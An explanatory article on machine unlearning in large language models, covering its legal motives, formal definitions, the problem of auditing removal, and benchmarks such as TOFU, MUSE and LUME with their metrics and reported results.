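# Unlearning in large language models: benchmarks such as TOFU and the difficulty of removing specific training facts

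## What it means to remove training data from a language model

Machine unlearning is the attempt to change a trained model so that it behaves as if certain examples had never been in its training data, without retraining it from the start. Yinzhi Cao and Junfeng Yang introduced the idea in 2015. Much of the early work dealt with classifiers, models that sort an input into one of a few categories. Researchers have since applied the idea to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, where even defining successful removal is much harder.

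### How text gets into a model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next, and it writes by drawing from those probabilities again and again. Training adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers inside it, so as to lower a quantity called the loss. For a text with tokens x₁, x₂ and so on, the loss adds up one term per token:

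loss = − Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

If the model gives the correct next token a probability of 0.5, that token adds about 0.69 to the loss, and at a probability of 0.01 it adds about 4.6. Developers first run this process on an enormous amount of general text (pretraining), then continue it on a much smaller set of chosen examples (fine-tuning).

Most of what a model learns from a text is general, such as grammar or the usual shape of a news story, but models sometimes memorize text. Under the most common definition, as described by Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025) in *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models*, a text is memorized if some prompt makes the model reproduce it. Each training step shifts a great many weights slightly, and every later step starts from the result, so no part of the weights holds a given article the way a folder holds a file.

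### Who wants data removed

The oldest motive for removing training data is privacy. Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data-protection law, gives people a right to make organisations erase their personal data, and much early research on unlearning started from this right. Copyright became a motive later. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, note that several newspapers have sued OpenAI and Microsoft over the alleged unauthorised use of their articles. Another motive is to remove dangerous knowledge, such as how to make a biological weapon. The concern in this case is what a user could do with the model's answers, rather than anyone's claim over a particular document.

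Xu and colleagues also cite the 15 million euro fine that the Italian data-protection authority imposed on OpenAI in November 2024 as a case of regulators responding to memorized data. The example is weaker than it looks because refusing to erase someone's data from a model is not among the accusations listed in the judgment of the Tribunale di Roma (2026), the court that heard OpenAI's challenge. OpenAI was accused of failing to demonstrate a legal basis for training on personal data, having a deficient privacy policy, having no system for checking users' ages, not reporting a data breach, and failing to run an information campaign.

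The court annulled the order on 18 March 2026 because the Italian authority should have handed the case to Ireland, whose regulator had recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as the company's European establishment since 15 February 2024. The law firm ADVANT Nctm stresses in *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) that the court never reached the merits, and presumes that the Irish authority will now take them up. According to PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed*, the annulled fine was the only GDPR fine any authority had imposed over the launch of a generative AI system.

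In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, issued an opinion on whether a model itself contains personal data. Under that opinion, a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of getting the data out, through deliberate extraction or ordinary queries, is insignificant. The authorities judge this case by case. A developer relying on unlearning would probably have to show that the model meets this standard, and showing that it declines to answer would not be enough.

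### What a request can mean

For example, a local newspaper that reported a pharmacist's bankruptcy in 2009 might want its article removed from a model. This request is the easiest to state because the target is a specific text that a developer can look up.

The pharmacist probably cares less about the article than about the fact that she went bankrupt. That fact may also appear in a court notice and an old forum thread. If the developer retrained the model without the article, the new model could still learn about the bankruptcy from those texts. Retraining would then have removed the article's influence completely without helping her.

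She might also ask for the removal of everything about her, which would include texts mostly about other subjects, such as her business partner, her street, or the football club she once sponsored. A whole domain of knowledge, such as the handling of dangerous pathogens, is even harder to isolate, because ordinary biology textbooks contain part of it and no one can draw a sharp line between it and the rest of biology.

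A request comes with its own list of training examples only when the target is an article. Qiu and colleagues report that for people, books and capabilities, researchers usually collect or write a set of texts about the target and then make the model unlearn them. This step, called forget-set curation, determines much of the outcome before any algorithm runs. Xu and colleagues warn that a model may have learned facts from records nobody has identified, and that a convenient set of texts can omit some of those records.

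Even with the target settled, a developer can do quite different things about it, and Xu and colleagues take care to keep them apart.

- The developer can delete the record, taking the 2009 article out of the stored training data. This matters for the next model. The model already in use does not change, and it goes on completing sentences about the pharmacist as before.
- The developer can suppress the answer, with a filter or with extra training that makes the model decline questions about her finances. The fact may still come out if somebody phrases the question differently. A refusal can also give something away, since a model trained without the article would have no reason to treat this one pharmacist as a delicate subject.
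- The developer can try to remove the influence, changing the weights until the model responds to her name as it would have done if the article had never been in the training data. It might then say that it has no information, or make a bad guess.

The last of these is unlearning in the strict sense. A deployed chatbot may also search documents or keep notes on past conversations, and Xu and colleagues point out that these stores can bring the information back after a developer has changed the weights.

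### The formal definition

Call the training data D. The forget set F is the part of D whose influence should go, and the retain set, D∖F, is everything else. The training procedure A involves chance, since the weights start from random values and the examples arrive in random order. Training twice on the same data therefore gives two different models, and A(D) stands for a whole distribution of possible results. A reference model is a draw from A(D∖F): a model trained in the same way, but without the forget set. An unlearning procedure U takes the trained model and the forget set and returns a changed model. Exact unlearning requires that

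U(A(D), F) has the same distribution as A(D∖F).

*Making AI Forget You* (2019) states this condition for a single record and likens it to perfect secrecy in cryptography. In this analogy, retraining from scratch is like the one-time pad, a cipher that is simple and perfectly secure but too cumbersome for general use. The condition is very strict because, as Xu and colleagues emphasise, it applies to the full distribution of models that the randomness of training can produce. A developer who asks the unlearned and retrained models a thousand questions and gets matching answers has therefore not shown that the condition holds.

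Approximate unlearning settles for less. In the version with a guarantee, a small number ε limits how far the two distributions may differ, and a second small number δ allows for rare failures of that limit. Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, define it for one removed record. Written for a forget set, it requires for every set T of possible models that

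P(U(A(D), F) ∈ T) ≤ exp(ε) · P(A(D∖F) ∈ T) + δ

and that the same inequality holds with the two probabilities swapped. Let T be all the models that answer "yes" when a user asks whether the pharmacist went bankrupt, and suppose that 2% of reference models do so by luck. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, between 1.8% and 2.2% of unlearned models may do so. Someone who sees the answer learns almost nothing about whether the article was ever in the training data. Differential privacy, a guarantee that no single record much changes the distribution of trained models, is sufficient for this but not necessary, and Guo and colleagues note that most models trained under it lose significant accuracy.

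Later theory extends the guarantee to many deletions at once. *Tight Bounds for Machine Unlearning via Differential Privacy* (2023) uses such a definition to study deletion capacity, the number of records a procedure can remove before the model's error rises past a set limit. *System-Aware Unlearning Algorithms* (2025) criticizes the standard definition because a procedure can fail it even after retraining from scratch on a selected part of the data, minus the deleted records. The criticism seems fair, at least where the concern is what an intruder could find in the developer's system.

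Requiring only that the unlearned weights lie close to those of a reference model, without comparing probabilities, does not ensure that the data's influence is gone. Guo and colleagues show this with a linear model in which each training example has its own feature, and so its own weight. The weight is non-zero if the example was in the data and exactly zero if it was not. A procedure that shrinks the weight to 0.001 brings the model very close to the reference model, but anyone who looks at the weight can still tell that the example was there.

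Their remedy was to take a single corrective step, computed from the curvature of the loss, and to add random noise during training to hide whatever the step leaves behind. They proved that this works for linear classifiers, whose loss has a single lowest point, unlike that of a large neural network.

### From classifiers to language models

Besides corrections of this kind, earlier research on classifiers produced sharded training, which splits the data among several separate models so that a deletion affects only one of them. Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Unlearning in LLMs*, judge that these early approaches generally fail at modern scale, because even partial retraining takes too much compute and because the data can't be split up after a model has been trained. In 2023, Jang and colleagues used a cruder method on language models, reversing ordinary training to raise the loss on the text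 the model should forget. Many later methods are attempts to make this less destructive.

Qiu and colleagues observe that fully retraining a large language model is generally infeasible and that outside auditors cannot access the proprietary data. They therefore replace the reference model with a looser standard of success, which requires that the model no longer memorize the content of the forget set and that it preserve everything else.

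This is practical, but it is a different goal. A model that never saw the 2009 article would still find many of its sentences fairly predictable, because local newspapers all use much the same style. A method that pushes the probability of those sentences towards zero meets the looser goal but makes them less likely than the reference model does, a failure known as over-forgetting.

### Why the final weights prove nothing

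Suppose a developer says it has removed the article and hands over the new weights. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that an auditor cannot verify this by examining the weights, because different datasets can lead to the same weights.

The argument starts from how training works. At each step the computer takes a batch of examples, works out how each one would move the weights to lower the loss, and applies the average. The larger the batches, the more alike their averages tend to be. If σ² measures how much the update varies between examples and b is the batch size, the chance that a batch's update lies at least ε from the overall mean is at most σ²/(bε²), where ε is a distance between weights, unrelated to the ε above. So for a batch that contains the pharmacist's article, there is likely to be another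 without it that moves the weights in almost the same way.

A developer who has kept a log of the training run can exploit this by editing the log to replace every batch that contained the article with a substitute. The altered log describes a run that never used the article but ends in the same weights. Under any definition based only on weights, the model has then both learned and unlearned the article, even though the developer has done no unlearning. Thudi and colleagues call this forging. They compare it to keeping your Lego castle intact when a friend asks for his bricks back, by painting them to look like another friend's and pretending you never used his.

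"On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning" tests whether training without a given record can produce nearly the same weights as training with it. The experiment used LeNet-5, a small network for recognising handwritten digits. For a step that used the record, the researchers drew random batches from the remaining data and kept the one whose update came closest to the original. With batches of 1,000 images, the straight-line distance between the resulting weights and the originals was only about 0.000001. The paper concludes that unlearning is well defined only as a property of the procedure, and that auditors can verify only that the developer ran a particular procedure.

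Forging a training log now appears to be less of a practical threat. Repeating a training step on different hardware can give slightly different numbers, because computers round sums differently depending on the order of addition, so an auditor who replays a log has to tolerate some error. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, measured that error for several types of network, including the transformers that underlie language models. Existing forgeries produced much larger errors, often by several orders of magnitude, so a careful auditor would catch them. This check requires the complete training log, so it doesn't help an auditor who has only the final weights. It also fails if the data contain an exact duplicate of the removed record, since the duplicate produces an identical update.

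Thudi and colleagues suggested verifiable computation as a way forward, and Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) built such a system in *zkUnlearner*. It uses zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique that lets a developer convince an outsider that it retrained on the data minus the deleted records, without revealing the data or the model. A proof alone would not stop a developer from picking convenient batches, so the system makes the choice of batches verifiably random. It also flags remaining examples whose updates look suspiciously like those of the deleted record.

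However, the system certifies retraining, which takes the computation that unlearning is supposed to avoid. To test less computationally demanding methods on language models, researchers have mostly used cases small enough that they can train the reference model themselves and compare behaviour. The best-known example is TOFU, a benchmark about invented authors.

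## How TOFU tests forgetting with invented authors

TOFU, short for Task of Fictitious Unlearning, is a collection of questions and answers about 200 invented authors. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) fine-tune a language model on all 200, make it unlearn a few of them, and compare the result with a model that never saw those few. They had in mind a private person who appears in a single Wikipedia article and wants a chatbot to stop answering questions about her. They were less interested in presidents and pop stars, who appear in so many documents that it is hard to say what forgetting them would mean.

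### Writing the authors

OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote the profiles. In a trial run of 50 authors, the researchers let the model choose the details, and the authors came out much alike. Most were born in the 1970s, most had a "magical" writing style, and their book titles often mentioned echoes, shadows, tides and whispers. This was a problem because other language models have learned from much the same text as GPT-4 and may produce similar details. Such a model could guess some answers without having seen the profiles, so researchers couldn't tell how much it had learned from them.

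For the final version, the researchers fixed most details in advance. They drew each author's birthplace, year of birth, gender, genre and parents' occupations at random from lists, and took words for the book titles from a catalogue of real books on the website Goodreads. GPT-4 then made up a name and an award, and wrote 20 questions about the author with detailed answers. The random choices could produce unlikely combinations. Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, for example, was born in Kuwait City in 1956 to a father who was a florist and a mother who was a game developer. The dataset has 4,000 question-answer pairs.

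### Learning and unlearning them

The researchers fine-tuned two models on these pairs: Llama-2-7B, a seven-billion-weight model from Meta, and Phi-1.5, a smaller one from Microsoft. They trained each model on the data five times and computed the loss only on the answers. To check that the models had learned the material, the researchers used ROUGE-L recall. This measure takes the longest sequence of words that the model's answer shares with the correct one, in the same order, and divides its length by that of the correct answer. Llama's score rose from 0.36 to 0.98, and Phi's from 0.44 to 0.87.

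A model that had never seen the authors still scored 0.36 because ROUGE gives credit for any matching words. For example, the correct answer to one question is that Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes in the genre of historical fiction. A model that gives the same sentence with "romance" in place of "historical fiction" scores 0.8.

Unlearning starts from the fine-tuned model. The forget set consists of 2, 10 or 20 authors (1%, 5% or 10% of the data), and the remaining authors form the retain set. The computation used for unlearning may grow only in proportion to the size of the forget set, which rules out retraining. Maini and colleagues chose this limit because the operator of a model as large as ChatGPT would receive unlearning requests that are tiny compared with its training data, and should be able to handle each with little computation. They concede that strict proportionality may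 not be the best way to express this requirement.

The researchers make the reference model by fine-tuning the original pretrained model in the same way on the retain set alone. This works only because the facts are invented. A model could still learn of the pharmacist's bankruptcy from other texts, but one fine-tuned without the 20 questions about Al-Kuwaiti has no other source for his mother's job. The researchers also don't have to repeat the pretraining, which takes by far the most compute, because it would be the same with or without him. This reasoning holds for models pretrained before TOFU. The dataset has been freely available online since 2024, so the pretraining data of newer models may include it.

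### The truth ratio

ROUGE is too crude to show whether a fact is gone, and a model may decline to answer a question while still favouring the right answer. TOFU's central measure, the truth ratio, therefore ignores what the model writes and looks at the probabilities it gives to prepared answers. For each question q, GPT-4 supplied a paraphrase ã of the correct answer and five wrong answers â that keep the wording of the paraphrase but change the fact. For the question about Montenegro, the paraphrase names historical fiction as her "primary literary genre", and one of the wrong answers has romance in its place. The truth ratio is

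R = (average over the five wrong answers of P(â | q)^(1/|â|)) ÷ P(ã | q)^(1/|ã|)

where |a| is the number of tokens in answer a.

The exponent corrects for answer length. If an answer has ten tokens and the model gives each a probability of 0.5, the whole answer has a probability of about 0.001, and the tenth root turns this back into 0.5. The formula uses a paraphrase because fine-tuning inflates the probability of the exact sentence in the training data, and an unlearning method could lower the probability of that sentence without removing the fact.

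Suppose the wrong answers average 0.10 and the right answer gets 0.50. The ratio is 0.2, so the model favours the right answer. If unlearning lowers the right answer to 0.11, the ratio rises to about 0.91, and the model hardly favours the right answer over the wrong ones. If the method overshoots and lowers it to 0.02, the ratio is 5 and the model favours the wrong answers, which is a form of over-forgetting.

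The truth ratio can understate a strong preference, because right and wrong answers share most of their words. If two ten-token answers differ only in the genre, and the model gives the right genre 100 times the probability of the wrong one, the ratio is 0.63 after taking the tenth root.

An unlearned model should match the spread of ratios that the reference model produces, rather than a ratio of exactly 1. Some wrong answers sound more plausible than the truth and others less, so even a model with no information about an author will have ratios on both sides of 1.

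### Forget quality

Each question in the forget set yields one truth ratio for the unlearned model and one for the reference model. Maini and colleagues compare the two sets of ratios with the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, a standard check of whether two samples could come from the same distribution. For each model, a curve shows the share of questions with a truth ratio of at most x, for every value x. The test statistic D is the largest vertical gap between the two curves. If 70% of the unlearned model's ratios are at most 0.8 but only 45% of the reference model's are, the gap at that point is 0.25, so D is at least 0.25. A t-test would compare only the averages and could miss a difference in the shape of the distributions.

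Forget quality is the p-value of this test, the probability of a gap at least this large if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution. A value close to 1 means the test found no sign of a difference. A value below the usual threshold of 0.05 means the unlearned model is distinguishable from the reference model.

The number of questions has an enormous effect on this score. With n questions per model, the test formula in the TOFU paper simplifies to

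p ≈ 2 · exp(−n · D²)

which is also the form that *Temper-Then-Tilt* (2026), a paper on a newer unlearning method, gives. The approximation is good for small p-values. Because n sits in the exponent, the same gap leads to very different scores on the three splits. The table also includes the p-values that Maini and colleagues report for Llama-2-7B before any unlearning, and the gaps that these imply under the formula.

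| Forget set | Questions | Gap at which p = 0.05 | p for a gap of 0.20 | p before any unlearning | Implied gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 40 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.45 |
| 5% | 200 | 0.14 | 7 × 10⁻⁴ | 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.41 |
| 10% | 400 | 0.10 | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 0.33 |

Before unlearning, the model's p-value is about 15 orders of magnitude lower on the 10% split than on the 1% split, although its gap is smaller. A method that leaves a gap of 0.20 passes easily on the 1% split but fails by a wide margin on the 10% split. Forget quality therefore cannot be compared across splits, and a pass on the 1% split is weak evidence of forgetting, because 40 questions are too few to reveal a moderate difference.

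Maini and colleagues checked the test on models whose training data they knew. Reference models trained on 90%, 95% and 99% of the data had p-values between 0.77 and 0.99 when compared with one another on forgotten authors, as they should. The pretrained Llama-2-7B, which was not trained on any of the invented authors, had p-values of 0.17 on the 1% split, 0.03 on the 5% split and 0.003 on the 10% split. Maini and colleagues count these among the cases that the test cannot tell apart, but two of the three fall below their own threshold. The reference model had probably learned the usual form of such answers from thousands of answers about other invented authors, and the pretrained model had not. Forget quality thus measures resemblance to a particular model, so a model never trained on the invented authors can still score poorly.

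It also falls well short of exact unlearning. TOFU compares one unlearned model with one reference model, and its distributions are over questions rather than possible models. The guidelines of a 2023 unlearning competition came closer to the definition by calling for more than 500 copies of each model. Maini and colleagues rejected this as far too expensive for language models.

### Model utility

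Maini and colleagues warn that a model reduced to gibberish may give right and wrong answers similarly low probabilities, and can then score well on forget quality. They therefore report a second number, model utility, for what the model should still know. It draws on three sets of questions at increasing distance from the forgotten authors: the retain set, questions about real authors, and general facts about the world. On each set they take three measurements:

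- the probability of the correct answer, which for real authors and world facts means its share among several choices;
- the ROUGE score of the answer that the model writes;
- 1 − R, where R is the truth ratio, or zero if R is above 1.

Model utility is the harmonic mean of the nine results:

model utility = 9 ÷ (1/s₁ + 1/s₂ + … + 1/s₉)

A single low score pulls the harmonic mean down sharply. Eight scores of 0.8 and one of 0.05 have a harmonic mean of 9 ÷ (10 + 20) = 0.30, while their ordinary mean is 0.72. A method that badly damages one kind of knowledge therefore gets a low average even if the other eight scores are high.

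McKinney, Thudi and colleagues (2026), in *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era*, reran the benchmark on Llama-2-7B and measured a utility of 0.60 to 0.61 for the reference models, well below 1. A score of about 0.6 after unlearning therefore means little or no damage.

### The first results

In 2024, Maini and colleagues tried four simple unlearning methods, none of which worked. Gradient ascent raises the loss on the forget set, two variants add a term to preserve performance on the retain set, and preference optimisation trains the model to reply that it does not know.

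On the 1% split, the models kept their utility but forgot very little. Even though the test is most lenient on this split, no method reached the 0.05 threshold with either model. For Llama-2-7B, forget quality never rose above 0.01, meaning a gap of at least 0.36, compared with 0.45 before unlearning. Phi-1.5 did worse, with every p-value below 0.001, and doubling the training to ten passes did not bring it up to the threshold.

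On the larger splits, some models reached a high forget quality but were no longer very useful. Within two passes, some had begun to write gibberish on all four sets of questions. When the researchers asked one Llama model about the future plans of an invented author called Raven Marais, its answer ended by repeating the word "running". The variants that used the retain set did better than those that used only the forget set. But in two of them, utility collapsed while forget quality improved, then recovered as forget quality declined again, so the result depends a good deal on when the run is stopped.

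The damage was worst on material close to the forgotten authors. McKinney and colleagues later reran gradient difference, one of the variants that protect the retain set, on the 5% split. The unlearned model's ROUGE scores were 0.26 on the retained invented authors, 0.57 on real authors and 0.82 on world facts, compared with 0.98, 0.95 and 0.89 for the reference model. On the forgotten authors, the unlearned model scored 0.13, far below the reference model's 0.40, so it had lost even the ordinary wording that a model picks up without knowing the facts.

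Maini and colleagues see a general reason for this. Training usually aims to make a model generalise, whereas unlearning one author requires a change that does not affect any other author. They were not surprised that unlearning biographies could lead to wrong answers about Barack Obama.

### Scores since then

Later work reports better results. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026) reports forget quality between 0.919 and 0.999 on all three splits for NPO, SimNPO and AltPO, three methods derived from preference optimisation, though a prompt written as if from an authority still drew out an author's exact birthplace. In a single run, the method in *Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures* (Mahmood, Bhuiyan and colleagues, 2026) reached 0.99 on the 10% split with a utility of 0.62, the same as before unlearning. McKinney and colleagues' own method scored 0.87 on the 5% split and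 0.85 on the 10% split, with a utility of 0.57 on both.

Not every recent test is so favourable. *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest* (2026) found that on the 10% split, with models of one and three billion weights, only NPO and the paper's own method achieved meaningful forget quality. Scores for a single method also vary a great deal from one paper to the next. On the 10% split, SimNPO scores 0.02 in McKinney and colleagues' rerun, 0.45 in the figures from its inventors that Mahmood and colleagues quote, and above 0.9 in *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*

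Part of this spread is an artefact of the p-value. With 400 questions, those three scores correspond to gaps of roughly 0.11, 0.06 and 0.04, so fairly small changes in how somebody runs the method can move it from failing to a near-perfect score. The stopping point also matters. McKinney and colleagues and the table that Mahmood and colleagues quote both give gradient ascent a forget quality of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ on the 10% split, but its utility is 0.63 in the first and zero in the second. McKinney and colleagues kept the version of each model with the highest product of the two scores, which was presumably an early one that had not yet collapsed.

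High scores on both measures can also conceal strange behaviour on the forget set, because model utility leaves out the forgotten authors. McKinney and colleagues give the example of Hina Ameen, an invented author who writes about geology. A model never trained on facts about her says, fluently but wrongly, that she writes horror. After unlearning with their method, the model produced a few garbled names and then repeated the word "Hina". Someone who saw that answer would guess that there was something to hide. McKinney and colleagues acknowledge the loss of fluency and say that much work remains before unlearned models match retrained ones.

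The rule limiting computation for unlearning has also loosened. McKinney and colleagues estimate the curvature of the model's behaviour on the retain set, so a smaller forget set does not reduce the computation their method needs. TOFU is small enough that retraining is a realistic alternative. On Phi-1.5, the most thorough version of the estimate took about as long as fine-tuning the model again without the forgotten authors, although faster versions came close in quality.

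### Criticism and revision

Some of the criticism has come from TOFU's own maintainers. Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025), a group that includes Maini and two other TOFU co-authors, built *OpenUnlearning*, a common software framework for unlearning benchmarks. TOFU's code page now directs users to it. They object that TOFU tests models on the same questions used in training. A method may then learn to respond differently to those particular sentences, and its score will overstate how much the model has forgotten.

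Their revision adds paraphrased questions and more invented authors, written with the same version of GPT-4 and the same prompts, whom no model has trained on. Membership inference tests, which try to judge from a model's outputs whether a text was in its training data, can compare the forget set with this unseen material. The revision also adds Llama 3 models with one, three and eight billion weights to Llama-2-7B and Phi-1.5, after users complained of those two models' poor quality and trouble with how they split text into tokens. A new fluency score, from a classifier that detects gibberish, covers answers about the forgotten authors and should catch cases like Hina Ameen's. The published version of *OpenUnlearning* includes 13 unlearning methods.

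The revision also makes the term "truth ratio" ambiguous. Dorna and colleagues divide the probability of the right answer by the sum of the right and wrong probabilities, so a higher number means more remaining knowledge. With 0.50 for the right answer and 0.10 for the wrong one, their version gives 0.83 where the original gives 0.2. They describe the original as the smaller of the ratio and its inverse, which is not the formula in the 2024 paper. Under that description, a model that makes the wrong answer five times as probable as the right one, a ratio of 5, would also score 0.2, the same as a model that still knows the right answer.

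Another objection is that forget quality changes greatly with the wording of the prepared right answer, as Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025) found in *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*. They also show a model whose score had improved while it still recited, word for word, answers it was supposed to have forgotten. Paraphrasing the questions does not remove the dependence on the answer's wording.

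Dorna and colleagues accept that popular benchmarks, including TOFU, may not reflect how models learn and unlearn. They also question the use of one forget set and one retain set, and call for more realistic but still controlled benchmarks.

### What TOFU leaves out

TOFU's largest omission is that it doesn't test the forgetting of facts learned in pretraining. The model learns about the invented authors in a short round of fine-tuning, and unlearning begins straight afterwards. A fact learned in pretraining may have been followed by a vast amount of further training, all of it building on weights that the fact had helped to shape. Maini and colleagues call this a limitation by design. If the facts had come from the web, they could not have controlled how often each one appeared in training, or trained a reference model with so little compute.

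TOFU also lacks facts with many sources, because everything a model learns about an author it must forget comes from 20 question-answer pairs, all of them in the forget set. PISTOL, a later benchmark that Dorna and colleagues describe as building on TOFU, adds relationships between entities to study how these affect unlearning.

TOFU tests whether a model can forget everything about an invented author. It has no task for removing one fact about a person while keeping the rest, as when a pharmacist wants a model to forget her bankruptcy but still give her shop's address. Maini and colleagues left the removal of single facts for later work because nobody yet knew how to make a model forget a whole person.

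Finally, TOFU gives the developer the complete forget set and the exact retain set, so neither has to be curated. Maini and colleagues expect that finding a suitable retain set will be a challenge in real cases. They suggest looking for texts close in meaning to the forget set, since unlearning most damages the knowledge nearest to its target. They also propose that a future version of the benchmark could forbid methods from using the original retain set.

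## Benchmarks that use real books, news and people

TOFU uses invented authors, so a model fine-tuned without the forget set can serve as a reference model that lacks the information. This does not work for a famous novel or person, which probably appeared in the model's pretraining data. Some benchmark designers have therefore looked for real text that a particular model has not seen. Others test what a released model has already learned, without using a reference model.

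### News articles and Harry Potter

*MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses BBC news articles from after August 2023 and the Harry Potter novels. For the news, the researchers chose Llama-2-7B, which Meta had released before the articles appeared. For the novels, they chose ICLM-7B, whose pretraining data do not include the books. They fine-tuned each model on the forget and retain sets together, and made the reference model by fine-tuning on the retain set alone, as in TOFU.

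The forget sets contain about 0.8 million tokens of news and 1.1 million of Harry Potter, compared with 0.15 million for TOFU by the researchers' count. The news articles to be forgotten are chosen at random. For the novels, the retain set comes from a fan wiki about the series, so a method has to remove the books from the model but keep what fans have written about them.

The name is short for Machine Unlearning Six-Way Evaluation. The first three of the six criteria reflect what the owner of a text might want, and the other three what a developer needs:

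- The model should not recite the text. The researchers give it the start of a passage and use ROUGE-L to compare its continuation with the original.
- It should not be able to answer questions about the text. GPT-4 wrote the questions, and each answer appears word for word in the passage.
- Nobody should be able to tell that the text was in the training data. A membership inference test tries to separate the forgotten text from similar unseen text, and the score compares its success on the unlearned model with its success on the reference model.
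- The model should still answer questions about the retain set.
- It should remain useful when the forget set is larger.
- It should remain useful after several removal requests in a row.

The table gives ROUGE scores out of 100 for four of the eight methods that Lee and colleagues tested. NPO (negative preference optimisation) is a gentler method related to gradient ascent, and the penalty in the fifth row discourages changes to the model's predictions on retained text. Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich had designed the "Who's Harry Potter" method for these novels.

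| Model | News: reciting | News: questions | News: retained | Books: reciting | Books: questions | Books: retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 58.4 | 63.9 | 55.2 | 99.8 | 59.4 | 66.9 |
| Reference model | 20.8 | 33.1 | 55.0 | 14.3 | 28.9 | 74.5 |
| Gradient ascent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| NPO | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| NPO with penalty | 26.9 | 49.0 | 45.4 | 17.0 | 25.0 | 44.6 |
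| Who's Harry Potter | 19.7 | 21.2 | 28.3 | 18.0 | 55.7 | 63.6 |

Gradient ascent and plain NPO destroyed the models within a single pass over the forget set. The penalty prevented this, but the model unlearning news still answered many questions it should have failed, and the model unlearning novels lost a third of the knowledge it was meant to keep. Small differences in these scores mean little, because the 95% confidence interval for the reference model's score of 33.1 runs from 26.8 to 39.5.

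The model in "Who's Harry Potter" almost stopped reciting the novels but answered questions about them nearly as well as before, which shows that unlearning can remove a text's wording and leave most of its facts. That might satisfy a publisher worried about copying, but not the pharmacist, who wants the fact itself removed.

Most methods also failed the membership test, in which the reference model scores zero and anything within 5% of zero counts as a pass. NPO with the penalty scored −95.8% on the news, compared with −99.8% before unlearning, so the articles remained almost as easy to detect. Another variant of NPO, which continued ordinary training on the retain set, scored 105.8%. It over-forgot the articles, making them so improbable that they became easy to detect again. Only gradient ascent came close to zero on the news, at 5.2%, but that model could no longer answer anything.

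To test larger requests, Lee and colleagues increased the news forget set from 0.8 to 3.3 million tokens. Utility fell as the set grew. They then split the 3.3 million tokens into four batches and removed them one after another. The models tended to become much less useful with each request. Lee and colleagues point out that developers can't always avoid this by collecting requests and handling them together, because the GDPR sets a deadline of 30 days. They ran both tests only on gradient ascent, NPO and their variants.

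MUSE uses real documents and includes a reference model, but the model being tested for unlearning still learned those documents through fine-tuning. In the Harry Potter half, it is also unclear exactly what the model should forget, because the fan wiki describes much of what happens in the novels. This overlap probably helps explain why the reference model scores 28.9 on questions about books it was not trained on. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has since used the same novels for questions that require several steps of inference.

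### Novels, identity numbers and a competition

In *LUME*, Ramakrishna, Wan and colleagues (2025) object that a model may know Harry Potter from Wikipedia or social media. For their first task, they therefore had a language model write 393 short novels of 150 to 200 words, with randomly chosen characters and places. The second task uses 405 invented biographies that include a birthday, phone number, email address, home address and US Social Security number. The Social Security numbers all start with 900, which no real one does. The third task uses 589 real biographies from Wikipedia. For each task, about half the documents form the forget set and the rest form the retain set.

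The researchers fine-tuned OLMo models with one and seven billion parameters until the models had memorized all three collections. OLMo's pretraining data are public, so the researchers know that the real biographies were already in them. The models were therefore trained on these biographies in both pretraining and fine-tuning, and the task does not isolate either kind of learning.

The same group used the data for a public competition, described in *SemEval-2025 Task 4* (Ramakrishna, Wan and colleagues, 2025). Twenty-four teams made more than 100 submissions. They submitted code, which the organisers ran within a time limit on documents the teams had never seen. These rules prevented teams from scoring highly by training OLMo on the retain set alone, without unlearning anything.

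The final score averages three numbers. The first combines forgetting and retention results from document completion and question answering. The second is a membership inference score, which is 1 if the membership test does no better than chance. The third is accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Any seven-billion-parameter model that fell below 75% of its original MMLU accuracy was excluded.

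| Team (7B model) | Forgetting and retaining | Membership | MMLU | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AILS-NTUA | 0.827 | 0.847 | 0.443 | 0.706 |
| ZJUKLAB | 0.944 | 0.048 | 0.471 | 0.487 |
| YNU | 0.834 | 0.139 | 0.436 | 0.470 |
| SHA256 (disqualified) | 0.964 | 0.894 | 0.275 | 0.711 |

The winning team, AILS-NTUA, used gradient difference, one of the first methods tried on TOFU. It worked through the forget set in small chunks, each mixed with a larger amount of retained text, and trained only a small set of added weights. Its lead came entirely from the membership score. The model's MMLU accuracy fell from 0.494 to 0.443, it responded to some prompts with garbage, and it scored only 0.49 on completing the novels it was supposed to keep. The team SHA256 would have won if the organisers had not set a minimum MMLU score.

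The second-placed team, ZJUKLAB, merged two models that it had unlearned with different settings, so that one would offset the other's excesses. Ramakrishna and colleagues take the merged model's very low membership score as a sign that some information remained, but the formula, 1 − 2·|AUC − 0.5|, gives the same result when a model has forgotten too much. (AUC measures how well the test separates the two groups of texts, with 0.5 meaning chance.) The team argues in *ZJUKLAB at SemEval-2025 Task 4* (2025) that membership scores and ROUGE are not enough to show that unlearning has succeeded.

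The organisers did not compare entries with a reference model, saying that this would have meant repeating the pretraining. Only the real biographies required that. For the invented novels and biographies, they could have made a reference model by fine-tuning OLMo on the retain set, a shortcut they had kept the teams from taking.

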